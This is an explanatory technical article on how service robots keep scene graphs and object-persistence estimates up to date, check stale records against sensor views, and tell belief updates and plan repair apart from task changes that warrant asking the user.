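# How a robot checks its stored picture of the world and when it asks before changing a task

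## What the robot stores, and what counts as changing its task

A service robot fetches, carries and puts away things for people in homes, hospitals and workplaces. It works from a stored description of its surroundings, and that description goes out of date when people move things. Suppose a user at a desk asks the robot to bring the blue mug from the kitchen counter. The robot saw the mug there that morning and stored its location, but when it reaches the kitchen, its camera shows that the counter is empty.

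The robot can now correct its records so that they no longer show a mug on the counter, open the dishwasher and look inside, or bring a red mug that it sees on the shelf instead. A user would hardly notice the correction and would probably welcome the look in the dishwasher. But bringing the red mug could be a mistake, because the robot can't tell by looking whether any mug will do or whether the user keeps the red one for rinsing paintbrushes.

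Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe nearly the same case in *Environment Modeling for Service Robots From a Task Execution Perspective*. Residents move a box of milk, the robot doesn't notice in time, and the map it prepared no longer helps. The researchers attribute the problem to the home environment, where rooms run into each other, all sorts of objects lie in no fixed order, and most of those objects can move.

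### The environment model and the planner

The robot's environment model is everything it has stored about its surroundings: maps, objects, and the objects' places and states. Its base layer is a geometric map. One common form, the occupancy grid, divides the floor into small squares and marks each as free or blocked. The robot can use this map to locate itself and reach the kitchen without hitting a door frame, but not to interpret the words "blue mug". Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* that commands in ordinary language need entities and relations to refer to, which a purely metric map lacks. So the robot also keeps a record of each object it has recognised, with its class (mug), some attributes (blue), its position and the time it was last seen.

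A scene graph ties these records together. Its nodes are objects, furniture and rooms, and its edges are relations such as "on" or "inside". Computer vision researchers first used scene graphs to describe what a photograph shows. The formal definition is short: given a set of objects O and a set of relation types R, the edges are a subset of O × R × O, which means that every edge is a triple of subject, relation and object. The robot's graph of the kitchen that morning has five nodes (kitchen, counter, dishwasher, shelf, blue mug) and four edges:

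| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| counter | inside | kitchen |
| dishwasher | inside | kitchen |
| shelf | inside | kitchen |
| blue mug | on | counter |

A graph of a whole home has the same form with more layers. In *Integrated Exploration and Sequential Manipulation on Scene Graph with LLM-based Situated Replanning* (2026), the house is the root, with rooms below it, then the containers and surfaces in each room, then the objects they hold. These layers let a planner with a job in the kitchen ignore everything under the bedroom node. Other graphs include the robot as a node, or an edge from a switch to the lamp it controls.

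The planner is the program that turns a request into a sequence of actions. It has a description of each action that lists its preconditions, which must be true before the robot can do it, and its effects, which are true afterwards. *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical description of "pick". The preconditions are that the robot's hand is empty and that the robot and the object are at the same location. The effects are that the robot is holding the object, the robot's hand is no longer empty, and the object is no longer at that location. The planner chains actions together so that the effects of one satisfy the preconditions of the next. For the mug, this gives a four-step plan: drive to the counter, pick up the blue mug, drive to the desk, and put it down.

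One precondition in that chain, that the mug is on the counter, doesn't result from any action in the plan. The planner took it from the last row of the table. If that row is stale, meaning it was true when the robot recorded it but no longer is, the plan is logically valid but fails at the counter. Giberna and colleagues distinguish motion that a robot watches from motion it can only infer, such as when a chair turns up in a new place. The mug is a harder case than the chair because the robot can only infer that it moved from its absence.

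### Why a missing record misleads

The stale row records a positive fact that is no longer true, but planners can also be wrong about facts that nobody stored. Most planners rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the record doesn't contain or imply as false. Reiter (1977) set out the idea in *On Closed World Data Bases*, using an airline as an example. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, we can conclude that the flight doesn't go there. The assumption also keeps the database small. In another of Reiter's examples, four teachers and three students make twelve possible pairings, and the database lists only the four that hold and leaves the other eight to be inferred false. But Reiter required whoever uses the assumption to know everything about the matter in question. An airline can meet this condition because it decides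 its own timetable. A robot in a kitchen can't, because nobody decides the kitchen's contents that way or reports them to the robot.

Under the closed-world assumption, the five-node graph implies that the dishwasher and the shelf are empty, because no edge places anything in or on them. The robot therefore concludes that the red mug, which is actually on the shelf, doesn't exist. Correcting the graph makes things worse. When the robot correctly deletes the edge between the blue mug and the counter, no edge gives that mug a location, so the precondition of "pick" fails everywhere. A closed-world planner then returns no plan and the robot gives up, where a person would start opening doors to look for a mug.

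The fault lies in how the planner reads the graph. In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robots whose behaviour people can check, Quartey (2026) notes that a stored map becomes closed-world only when a program treats the facts in it as complete. A planner could therefore read the map differently, but Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues (2010) reject three obvious approaches in *Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds*, which concerns a robot that searches a damaged building for injured people. The robot could assume a closed world and replan at each surprise, but it would replan frequently and often produce bad plans. It could look at everything before it starts, but it doesn't know how many things there are, so it can't know when to stop. Or it could prepare a branch of the plan for every possibility, which is impractical even when the possibilities are finite.

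Letting the robot reason about objects it hasn't found has worked better. Jiang, Walker and colleagues (2019) demonstrated this in *Open-World Reasoning for Service Robots* with a command to fetch an apple from the kitchen. The robot had no apple on record, so it created a hypothetical one that could be on any surface in the room, and planned as if it were on the cupboard. When it found no apple there, it replanned for the table, saw a real apple, substituted it for the hypothetical one and delivered it. If the table had been empty too, the robot would have tried the last surface, a bar, and if that had also failed, told the user that the kitchen held no apple. The demonstration didn't include success rates, and the system still makes a closed-world assumption about locations, because it assumes that every location is already known. If the blue mug were in a dishwasher that wasn't on the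 robot's list, a robot of this design would report that the mug isn't in the kitchen.

Xiao and colleagues go further and give each guess one of three values: true, false or unknown. A language model proposes guesses ("there may be a plate in the fridge") and the conditions for testing them. The planner heavily penalizes any action that relies on an unknown, so it tends to check first. Asked for a zero-sugar drink, their robot tried the refrigerator, picked up a can, found it wasn't sugar-free, and then found the right one on the kitchen island. In simulated households and on five tasks in a real home-like setting, planners that kept the guesses marked as uncertain did better than planners that treated them as facts. The researchers retried failed grasps until they worked, so the comparison concerns planning and is little guide to how often such a robot would finish the job unaided. Three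 values are also too coarse for the robot to rate the dishwasher as likelier than the shelf, or a sighting from this morning as better than one from last week.

### A belief, a plan, a task

Once the robot can continue after finding the counter empty, it matters what it changes to do so. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) represents a planning problem as a pair ⟨I, G⟩, where I is the initial state and G the goal, and a plan Π leads from I to G. When circumstances change, the pair becomes ⟨I′, G′⟩ and the planner needs a new plan Π′. Each of the robot's three options at the counter changes a different one of I, G and Π.

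A belief update changes only I, the robot's account of how things stand. When the robot finds the counter empty, it deletes the edge between mug and counter and marks the mug's location as unknown. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) explains that logicians use "update" for recording a change in the world and "revision" for taking in new information about a world that has stayed the same. The robot often can't tell whether someone moved the mug or whether it mistook a blue bowl for the mug that morning. It has to correct the same edge in either case, so "belief update" can cover both.

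Plan repair changes the plan Π but not the goal G. The robot adds two steps, opening the dishwasher and looking inside. If the blue mug is there, the robot carries it to the desk, as the user asked.

A task change alters either the result the user asked for (G) or a condition the user set on how the robot reaches it. Bringing the red mug is a task change even if it takes fewer steps than the dishwasher plan and the user ends up pleased.

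A task includes any conditions on how it is done, which are easy to overlook. *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (Sakçak and Verdoja, 2026) accounts for them by defining a task as a set of traces, where a trace is a complete run of states and actions. The set contains every run that would count as doing the job. A plan is a single sequence of actions, and it is feasible if the trace it produces is in the set. Plan repair replaces one acceptable run with another, while a task change alters which runs are acceptable. Suppose the user had added "stay out of the bedroom, the baby's asleep". A robot that brings the blue mug from the bedside table has delivered the right object, but it has changed the task by accepting a run that enters the bedroom.

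Sakçak and Verdoja's framework also shows how a robot could change its task without deciding to. A planner can merge nodes to keep its graph small, but this is safe only if no acceptable run becomes indistinguishable from an unacceptable one. If the planner merges the blue mug and the red mug into one node, "mug", then delivering either looks the same on the graph, and a plan that succeeds there may put the wrong mug on the desk.

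This notation doesn't specify who may change G. In the search-and-rescue system of Talamadupula and colleagues, one message format carries new objects, new facts and new goals to the planner, each in its own field, and the planner handles them the same way whether they came from a sensor or the human commander. That suits a team with a commander on the radio, but the designer of a household robot might well want the goal field to accept changes only from the user. Some planners instead choose new goals for themselves during execution. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) describes one approach that scores a candidate goal by its distance from the original, its consistency with the actions already taken, and the cost of the plan to reach it. The red mug would score very well because it is nearly the same object, the robot is already in the kitchen, and the shelf is within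 reach, but the score doesn't take the user's paintbrushes into account.

### The working loop

In recent robots, learned models do much of this work. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, and it often serves as the robot's planner. In Google DeepMind's system, such a model observes the room, works out the steps, talks to people and tracks progress until the job is done (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A vision-language-action model produces the robot's movements directly. At each step, it takes the current camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot's body, and produces a short sequence of actions (*MANGO*, 2026).

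With these models, it is harder to check whether a change affects the task or only the plan. A classical planner stores G as a formula, so anyone can check whether it has changed. Quartey observes that a model that takes its instruction in words may use the meaning of a request without ever expressing it in a form that a person or a program could check. The robot with the mug still has to go through the same sequence, whatever software it uses.

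1. Recall. The robot reads from its environment model the facts that the request depends on. Some of these are task premises, things the instruction takes for granted, such as that there is a blue mug at all. It also reads how old each fact is, since an old sighting deserves less trust than a fresh one.
2. Check. It drives to the counter and looks.
3. Compare. It sets what it sees against what it stored. A conflict between the two is a mismatch, provided that the robot had a clear view and a cereal box wasn't hiding the mug.
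4. Classify the mismatch. The robot works out whether the conflict touches only its beliefs, or the plan, or the task. Had it come in to water a plant, the missing mug would call for a belief update and nothing more. With the mug as the object of the errand the plan has to change too, and if no blue mug turns up anywhere, so may the task.
5. Decide. It acts, looks again or asks, depending on what a mistake would cost and what a question would cost.
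6. Ask if needed. It puts the choice to the user, for instance whether the red mug will do.
7. Record the result. The blue mug was in the dishwasher, so the graph gets a new edge with a new time.

The systems of Jiang and Xiao already run most of this loop. Jiang and colleagues' robot checks after every action whether the rest of the plan still reaches the goal, and plans again if it doesn't. It talks to the user when it takes the command, to settle what "fruit" means, and again if it fails. Xiao and colleagues assume that the task is achievable and let the robot keep guessing up to a fixed number of attempts. Both systems keep the goal as the user gave it, so neither needs to classify a mismatch as a possible task change, but neither can offer the red mug instead.

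Robots can fail to record the result. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026) includes a test in which a book moves from a bed to a box and then to a desk, and the robot fails if it goes back to the bed. A robot that erased the old location would pass that test, but erasing it might still be a mistake. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026), a resident falls ill and stays at home, and belongings move to new places during the illness. Nobody tells the robot about the illness. Summaries written by a language model reflected the new places but never recorded the illness behind them, and when the illness returned, the methods that had kept the history of sightings did better. So the robot should record that the mug was in the dishwasher this afternoon and keep the note that it was on the counter this morning.

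## How likely an old observation is still true

The robot stores a time with every sighting, but it can't judge from the time alone how far to trust the record. Six hours after the robot saw the blue mug on the counter, the mug may well have moved, while the counter almost certainly hasn't. To decide whether to rely on a record, the robot needs the probability that it is still true.

*Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Mapping in Semi-Static Environments* (Rosen, Mason and Leonard, 2016) uses survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. Here the event is the disappearance of a "feature", which can be anything a map contains, from a visual corner point to a coffee cup. The paper's method, the persistence filter, updates the probability that a feature is still there each time the robot looks for it. Most later work on the problem extends this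 method.

### The persistence filter

The robot starts from a survival prior, a curve S(t) that gives the probability that the mug stays on the counter for longer than t after the robot first sees it there. The simplest curve is the exponential S(t) = e^(−t/m), where m is the mean stay. If mugs stay on this counter for 12 hours on average, the probability that the mug is still there after 6 hours is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61.

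Then the robot looks. Its detector, the program that finds mugs in camera images, sometimes misses a mug that is there and sometimes reports one that isn't. Suppose its miss rate is 0.1 and its false-alarm rate is 0.02, and that at 6 hours it reports no mug. That result can come about in two ways:

- The mug is there and the detector missed it: 0.607 × 0.1 = 0.061.
- The mug is gone and the detector is right: 0.393 × 0.98 = 0.385.

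By Bayes' rule, the chance that the old observation is still true is 0.061 / (0.061 + 0.385) = 0.14. A second independent look that also finds nothing multiplies 0.061 by 0.1 and 0.385 by 0.98, which lowers the chance to 0.016.

| Looks at 6 hours | Chance that the mug is on the counter |
|---|---|
| none | 0.61 |
| one, no mug reported | 0.14 |
| two independent looks, no mug reported | 0.016 |
| one, mug reported | 0.99 |

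The robot usually looks at different times, so the mug could also have left between looks. The filter therefore keeps two running totals, "there" and "gone", which start at 1 and 0. Before each look, it moves from "there" to "gone" the share expected to have disappeared since the previous look. It then multiplies each total by the probability of the new detector result in that case. The chance that the mug is there is the "there" total divided by the sum of both.

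If the robot detects the mug on the counter at 3 hours but not at 6 hours, it updates its totals after each look. At 3 hours, the totals for "there" and "not there" are 0.779 and 0.221, and the detection changes them to 0.701 and 0.004. By 6 hours, 22% of the "there" total has moved to "not there", giving 0.546 and 0.159. The failed detection then changes them to 0.055 and 0.156. The chance that the mug is still there is now 0.26, nearly double what it would be without the sighting at 3 hours. Processing time per look doesn't grow with the number of looks, because the robot stores only the totals.

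When the probability falls below a chosen threshold, the robot removes the feature from its map. Rosen and colleagues tested these removals in simulation against a simple rule that uses only the detector's latest report. With error rates of 0.1, the filter's removals were correct more often, and it identified more of the real disappearances. The simple rule had a lower average error in some cases where the detector was very reliable and visits were rare, because the filter's confidence decays between visits even if the object hasn't moved.

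### Why a second look from the same spot adds little

The figure of 0.016 is correct only if the looks are independent. If a cereal box hides the mug, it will still hide it a second later, so the second look is certain to fail too. The miss rate of 0.1 is an average over many situations, so it doesn't apply to repeated looks in the same one. A camera delivers many frames a second, and a robot that counted each frame as a fresh look would become almost certain that the mug was gone before the robot had even moved.

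Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, studied the correlation between looks from nearby viewpoints, using a robot that looked for doors and signs. Their simpler correction gives each new look a weight α = d/3, capped at 1, where d is the distance in metres from the nearest earlier viewpoint. The new probability is α times the probability an independent look would give, plus (1 − α) times the old probability. For the mug, a second failed look from the same place leaves the chance at 0.14. A look from one metre away lowers it to about 0.10, and a look from three metres or more lowers it to 0.016.

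They chose the three metres by trial and error for a door detector. Distance is also a crude measure for a mug behind a box, since moving half a metre to the side may reveal the mug while backing straight up three metres may not. Their fuller model learns from data how quickly looks become independent, and the robot weighs the information it expects from a new viewpoint against the driving needed to reach it.

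### Things that leave and come back

The persistence filter assumes that an object never returns once it has gone, but mugs do return, usually after being washed. After two failed looks have lowered the probability that a mug is still there to 0.016, a clear detection raises it only to 0.42, because under this assumption either the detection is a false alarm or the mug was there all along and both looks missed it.

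*Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed and colleagues, 2025) adds an emergence filter to the persistence filter to estimate how long an absent object takes to reappear. It runs the persistence filter until the probability that the object is present falls below 0.05, then switches to the emergence filter until that probability rises above 0.95. It can also hold several survival curves for one object, such as a mug that stays either for twenty minutes or all night, and use whichever best fits recent observations. It learns the curves from past observations, so nobody has to supply a mean stay.

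The first test of Perpetua used a simulated room where four of eight landmarks came and went at intervals of 1 to 20 minutes. At each method's best prediction distance, the average gap between the estimated probability and the truth (1 for present, 0 for absent) was 0.010 for the better version of Perpetua and 0.125 for the persistence filter. Perpetua's lead over the next-best method was smaller in a real car park, photographed from the fourth and fifth floors of a building. In the fourth-floor view, which covers 28 spaces, Perpetua reached a balanced accuracy of 0.823, where guessing scores 0.5. A persistence filter modified to favour the latest observation reached 0.813, and the ordinary filter reached 0.512. Much of the benefit in this view may come from recovering quickly when a car returns. In the fifth-floor view, methods that only fit repeating rhythms did better at predictions more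 than 10 hours ahead.

In a home, the chance that an object is still where the robot saw it depends on the time of day, because people have habits. Suppose one resident takes the blue mug from the counter at seven every morning. The exponential curve gives a 0.61 chance that the mug is still there six hours after the robot saw it, whether the robot saw it at midnight or at six in the morning. The true chance is close to 1 in the first case and close to 0 in the second. Rosen and colleagues allowed the disappearance rate to vary with the time of day, as in an office that closes overnight, but someone has to know the schedule.

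In *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) describe a successor to Perpetua that can get a timetable from past data or from a language model, which they prompted with a description of a family's working week. Just after the robot looks, its forecast relies mostly on its observations. As hours pass without another look, the forecast relies more on the timetable, and in their first test it did so almost entirely after about five hours. That test included a "long weekend", in which the simulated Monday and Friday followed the weekend pattern. The average error was 0.042 with a timetable from data and 0.044 with one from the language model, compared with 0.066 for Perpetua and 0.151 for a method that only fitted rhythms. Recent looks can therefore correct the forecast when the family departs from its routine, but until the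 robot first looks on a holiday Monday, it still forecasts a working day.

The researchers also attached these estimates to the edges of a scene graph and sent a robot to find things in a three-room laboratory. The robot had two attempts per search, up to a week after its last map update. It succeeded in 69 of 100 searches, compared with 41 when it used a graph that kept only the last known places. In the 40 searches whose target had moved elsewhere, it succeeded 65% of the time with the estimates and never with the other graph. However, they moved the objects by hand on a fixed schedule, which created the regularity that the method relies on. The advantage would probably be smaller in a household with several people and no schedule.

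### Where the length of stay comes from

The mug example assumed a mean stay of 12 hours. If nobody knows the right value, Rosen and colleagues recommend a prior that spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the disappearance rate, between limits that someone has to choose. With limits that correspond to mean stays of 1 hour and 1,000 hours, the mug has a 0.66 chance of surviving its first 6 hours. If it does, its chance of surviving the next 6 rises to 0.85, because lasting that long is evidence that this mug tends to stay in place. An exponential curve with a fixed mean of 12 hours gives 0.61 for both periods, however long the mug has already been there.

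An image of the scene can supply a more specific prior. In *PreSIST* (Adkins, Ravisankar and Biswas, 2026), a vision-language model describes the scene and, separately, the object and whatever it touches. A language model then uses both descriptions to estimate when a quarter of comparable objects would have moved and when three quarters would have. These two times determine a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k sets whether the risk of moving rises (k above 1), stays constant (k = 1) or falls (k below 1) as the object stays longer. Estimates of 3.5 and 16.6 hours would reproduce the mug's exponential curve almost exactly. The persistence filter then runs on this prior as before.

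The method can predict different lifetimes for objects of the same class, depending on what is happening around them. It predicted that a cutting board someone was washing would stay at its last position for less than half a second, and that one resting on the counter would stay for 10 minutes to 2 hours. A table of lifetimes by class gave both boards 15 minutes to 2 days.

Adkins and colleagues tested the predictions on videos of kitchens, streets and a university campus, in which people had marked when more than 250 objects arrived and left. In the kitchens, the full method had an average error of 0.139, compared with 0.414 for the table of classes. Asking the vision-language model a single direct question did almost as well there (0.140), and did better in hour-long recordings of a lobby and outdoor tables (0.219, compared with 0.258 for the full method). The full method is therefore clearly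 more accurate than the table of classes, but the benefit of splitting the question into steps depends on the setting. It takes about eight seconds per object. A small network trained to imitate it takes 0.04 seconds, with an error of 0.165 in the kitchens.

PreSIST predicts how long an object keeps its exact position. If someone pushes a blue mug along the counter, PreSIST counts it as moved, although the scene graph edge "blue mug on counter" is still true. A robot that uses these predictions to decide how long to trust its scene graph edges will distrust some edges too early.

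In *Which Objects Stay?*, Canh, Zhang and Chong (2026) keep a separate record for each object. Their filter, HiPer, starts a new object's record from the histories of the 30 training objects most like it in looks and size. It doesn't use class names because the image-recognition model they tried named the exact type for only about a third of the objects. The filter then stores two numbers for the object, a and b, and a/(a + b) is the chance that it stays put for one more day. The filter adds to a for days in place and to b for departures. When the object turns up somewhere else, the filter keeps the same two numbers for it.

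In one example, two mugs start with the same expected lifetime of two days, so each has a 0.61 chance of staying in place for another day. The prior has the weight of 32 days of observations, with about 19.4 counted as days a mug stayed (a) and 12.6 as days it moved (b). If the robot sees one mug in place on each of the next 30 days, a rises to 49.4 and the mug's chance of staying another day rises to 0.80. If the other mug moves every second day, a and b each grow by 15 and its chance falls to 0.55. A filter with one fixed rate would still give both mugs the same forecast.

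In 120 simulated sequences of visits, HiPer gave an object that stayed a higher rank than one that left in about 91% of pairs, compared with 79% for a persistence filter with one tuned rate. Canh and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood, a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.69. HiPer scored 0.265, and the single-rate filter scored 0.341. With per-object learning switched off, HiPer's score rose only to 0.274, so most of the gain came from the starting histories.

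In scans of 47 real indoor environments, HiPer again beat the single rate (0.310 against 0.377), but learning per object made no measurable difference. Nearly half of the predictions came before the object had any history, so a difference would have been hard to detect. The evidence for learning per object is therefore a small gain in simulation, where objects were tracked perfectly within each visit.

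### Setting the time of the next check

The robot can also use a survival curve to schedule its next look. It picks the lowest probability it will accept, s, and looks again when the curve falls to that level. For the exponential curve, the wait is m × ln(p/s), where p is the probability now. Right after a sighting that is certain, p is 1, so with s at 0.8 the robot should look at the mug again after 2.7 hours. If p is only 0.99 because the detector sometimes raises false alarms, the wait is slightly shorter.

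The same calculation gives very different intervals for other objects. The table uses PreSIST's predictions for the cutting board on the counter and for a parked car. For a refrigerator, it uses a mean stay of ten years, one of the values Canh and colleagues set by hand.

| Object | Time until the chance falls to 0.8 | Time until it falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| cutting board on the counter | 7 minutes | 40 minutes |
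| parked car | 45 minutes | 2.7 hours |
| blue mug | 2.7 hours | 8.3 hours |
| refrigerator | 2.2 years | 6.9 years |

The right level depends on how much trouble a wrong record would cause compared with the trip, and the robot can postpone a check if other work will take it past the counter anyway. Some systems skip this calculation. The robot in *Build Once, Monitor Continuously* (2024) follows a fixed round and gives every area equal weight, which is simple but spends as much effort on the refrigerator as on the cutting board. In *Where Did I Leave My Glasses?*, Bogenberger, Harrison and colleagues (2025) instead raised an area's priority as the estimated stability of its objects fell, so their robot returned to the regions most likely to be out of date.

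The robot can also ignore a doubtful record until it has time to check it. In a grocery store test, Adkins and colleagues' system dropped every map point with a survival probability below 0.25 before calculating the camera's position. This reduced the average position error from 13.1 to 11.5 centimetres and cut the time for each calculation by more than half. In *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026), the robot treats an object as changed when the object's estimated consistency falls below a threshold, and rebuilds that part of its map.

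### Wrong priors

All these times are only as accurate as the prior. Canh and colleagues tried a hand-set table of plausible lifetimes: a day for bread, one to three days for a mug, years for a sofa. In their simulation it scored 0.545 (lower is better), much worse than one tuned rate for everything. With the correct class names the score improved to 0.390, which was still worse than the single rate. The table put objects in a sensible order but had the wrong time scale, which a schedule of checks depends on.

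HiPer itself failed in a similar way on a small real dataset in which objects moved between nearly every pair of visits. Its priors came from simulations where objects stayed put for weeks, and its penalty was 1.528, more than twice that of always predicting 0.5. A robot that assumes a mean stay of three weeks waits almost five days for the probability that an object is still in place to fall to 0.8, and in rooms like these most of its records would be stale by then. Retraining on the other rooms in the dataset improved HiPer's score to 0.498, but a single tuned rate still did better (0.427). The objects were so few and the changes so random that a more detailed prior could capture little.

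In the simulation, the filter scored no better with each object's true rate of disappearance than with the learned rates. Which object disappears next is mostly chance, so beyond a certain point the robot can become surer only by looking.

The robot can learn more from each look by considering nearby objects together. The basic filter treats every object separately, but if someone has cleared the plates from the counter, the mug has probably gone with them. *Online Probabilistic Change Detection in Feature-Based Maps* (Nobre, Heckman and colleagues, 2018) extends the filter to use such links, since features close together often stay or vanish together.

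### Two mugs that look alike

Suppose the household owns a second, identical blue mug that is on the same counter half the time. If the recorded mug is gone, the detector will report a blue mug on almost half of all looks instead of 2%. A detection at 6 hours then raises the chance that the recorded mug is still there from 0.61 to only about 0.75, but a robot with no record of the second mug will still calculate 0.99.

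Histories can end up attached to the wrong object as well. HiPer recognises objects largely by appearance, and it matched 93% of new objects in simulation, and 60% in the real scans, to objects already in its map. The simulator exaggerates the problem because it uses the same model for all objects of a type, but real kitchens often contain matching mugs. If one mug stays on the shelf and an identical one moves every day, a shared record won't accurately describe how often either one moves.

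The scene graph of Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues keeps a separate probability for each place, so "mug" can be likely on the counter and on the shelf at once, and the robot goes to the most likely place first. This works even if the robot confuses two mugs, unless the user wants a particular one. Bogenberger and colleagues compared shape as well as appearance, and in a demonstration their system told two balls apart and recognised a tennis ball when it came back. Two mugs from one set look the same and have the same shape, so the robot could tell them apart only by a chip or a stain, or by having watched where each one went.

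## Comparing stored facts with what the sensors show

Before setting out, the robot uses a survival curve to estimate the probability that the blue mug is still on the counter. Once in the kitchen, it can compare its records with what its camera shows. But it may have hundreds of records about the kitchen, most of them irrelevant to fetching the mug.

### The facts a plan still depends on

The robot needs to check the facts that the remaining steps of its plan depend on. It can find them by going through the steps in order and separating the preconditions that an earlier step brings about from those that have to hold already. Cui, Shuai and Chen (2020), in *Semantic Task Planning for Service Robots in Open World*, define the actions of a home robot in enough detail to do this. If the user's desk is in a study next to the kitchen, the mug errand breaks down as follows:

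| Step | Facts that must hold already | Facts that earlier steps bring about |
|---|---|---|
| go into the kitchen | the robot is in the study; the door is open | none |
| drive to the counter | the counter is in the kitchen | the robot is in the kitchen |
| pick up the mug | the mug is on the counter; the robot can grasp it; the hand is empty | the robot is at the counter |
| go back to the study | the door is open | the robot is in the kitchen |
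| drive to the desk | the desk is in the study | the robot is in the study |
| put the mug down | the desk can hold objects | the robot is at the desk; the mug is in its hand |

Facts drop off this list as the robot works. Once it holds the mug, the mug's old place on the counter no longer matters, but the door matters until the robot is back in the study. Cui and colleagues' monitor compares every change the sensors detect with the preconditions of all the remaining steps, and the robot replans as soon as one fails. If it sees someone close the door while it is still driving to the counter, it can deal with the door first. A robot that tests only its next step would not discover the closed door until it was standing there with the mug.

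The robot also replans when a change makes its task easier. In one scenario, a user asked for a coke and a beer, and the robot's records put the coke on the dining table and the beer in the cupboard. When the robot reached the table, it saw a beer there too, so it skipped the cupboard. Cui and colleagues ran five such scenarios in a simulated house and gave no success rates, so the scenarios show how the method works but not how reliable it is. The monitor can only detect changes that the sensors pick up, so if someone closes a door behind the robot, the record stays "open" until the robot turns round.

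An action's preconditions don't include the conditions that a user sets. Suppose the user asks the robot to keep out of whichever room the baby is sleeping in. No action has the cot's location as a precondition, so if someone moves the cot, a monitor that tests only preconditions would ignore the change, and the robot could enter the room where the baby is sleeping.

Sakçak and Verdoja give a test that covers such conditions as well. They ask what a reduced scene graph has to keep if plans made on it are to work on the full one. In their example, a robot must bring a mug to a desk in another room without entering one particular area on the way. They try four reduced graphs:

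1. The first graph leaves out the desk, so a planner can't tell whether the mug ended up on it.
2. The second keeps the desk but merges all areas into one. The robot can pick up the mug only if they are in the same area, so a planner can't tell whether "pick" will work.
3. The third separates the mug's area from the desk's, but merges the forbidden area with its neighbours. The result of every action is now clear, but a run through the forbidden area looks the same as a run around it.
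4. The fourth keeps the forbidden area separate as well, and it is sufficient.

The test has two conditions. Let κ be the mapping from full graphs to reduced ones, and let f(x, u) be the full graph after action u in state x. First, the current reduced graph must determine the reduced graph that follows each action: if κ(x) = κ(s), then κ(f(x, u)) = κ(f(s, u)) for every action u. The second graph fails this condition. Second, no unacceptable run may have the same reduced version as an acceptable one: c⁻¹(c(T)) = T, where T is the set of acceptable runs and c maps each run to its reduced version. The first and third graphs fail this second condition.

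Sakçak and Verdoja assume the full graph is correct, so their test identifies which facts matter but doesn't check whether they are still true. It does shorten the list of things to check, because an error in a detail that the fourth graph leaves out can't make the plan fail, provided the robot can still drive around inside the merged areas.

### Three states of a stored fact

The robot also has to record the result of each check. Cui and colleagues distinguish a belief, which the robot has confirmed by seeing it, from an assumption, which comes from the user's words or from past observations. In their action definitions, "pick up" requires a belief, not just an assumption, that the coke is on the table. "Find object" starts from the assumption and turns it into a belief if the robot sees the coke. Any plan that starts from an assumption therefore has the robot look for the coke before picking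 it up.

Their system has no separate state for a fact that the robot has checked and found false. The planner enters unknown facts as negated, the same form it would use for facts known to be false. In another of the five scenarios, the robot went to the cupboard for a coke recorded there and found none. It deleted the record, tried the kitchen table, and then found two cokes on the dining table. A rule that allows one assumption per place in each task kept it from returning to the cupboard. But after the deletion, its memory had no record that it had searched the cupboard, so the next request for a coke could send it there again.

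Apart from facts it has just confirmed, the robot therefore needs to tell three states apart:

| State | Example | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| not yet checked | it saw the blue mug on the counter this morning and hasn't looked since | look before relying on the record |
| checked and false | it had a clear view of the counter at three o'clock and saw no mug | search elsewhere, and keep the time of the look |
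| not in memory | it has never opened the dishwasher | treat the dishwasher as a place the mug could be |

If a robot looking for a mug treats "not in memory" as false, it never opens the dishwasher, because it has no record of the mug being there. This is the closed-world mistake. If it erases "checked and false", it searches the same counter twice. If it treats "not yet checked" as true, it may tell the user that the mug is in the kitchen when its only evidence is six hours old. When a cereal box blocks the robot's view, the record stays "not yet checked". A "checked and false" record becomes less reliable with age because someone may put the mug back.

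### Forcing the robot to write down what it saw

A robot can notice a mismatch, handle it correctly and still leave the stale fact in its memory. The omission costs nothing in the current task, because the planner has just seen the true state. The next task pays for it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, built a system that makes the correction compulsory. It surrounds a vision-language-action model, which moves the arm, with a planner and a written memory that has one entry for each place. In one of their tests, a user asks for food, and the entry for a covered pan lists a carrot. The system then works as follows:

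1. The planner, a vision-language model, reads the request, the user's preferences, the memory and the current camera image. The lid hides what is in the pan.
2. The planner orders the robot to lift the lid and labels this step "observe". A program that checks each plan allows at most one such step, and no other step may depend on it, so the planner can't schedule the grasp yet. The planner's instructions put the principle this way: "An entry licenses the look, not the grab."
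3. A second call to a vision-language model compares images from before and after and describes what has appeared. Its instructions are to describe the contents as if to someone who doesn't know what the robot is looking for. This makes it less likely to report the carrot merely because everyone expects one.
4. The system marks the description as an update that it still owes to the memory.
5. The planner writes its next plan. If the plan contains no memory update, a validator rejects it and the planner has to revise it.
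6. The update replaces the old entry, and the robot continues with the rest of the plan.

In a single run, Wang and colleagues put meat under the lid, and the robot replaced "carrot" with "meat" in its memory. It then served nothing because the user was vegetarian.

They also hid lettuce, toast and ham under coloured lids and swapped them after the robot had stored their locations. The planner got 9 of 12 steps right after the swap, 12 of 12 when the memory was correct, and 8 of 10 when the robot had to search without a memory. With so few steps, the difference between 9 of 12 and 8 of 10 means little, but the planner still got most steps right despite the outdated entries.

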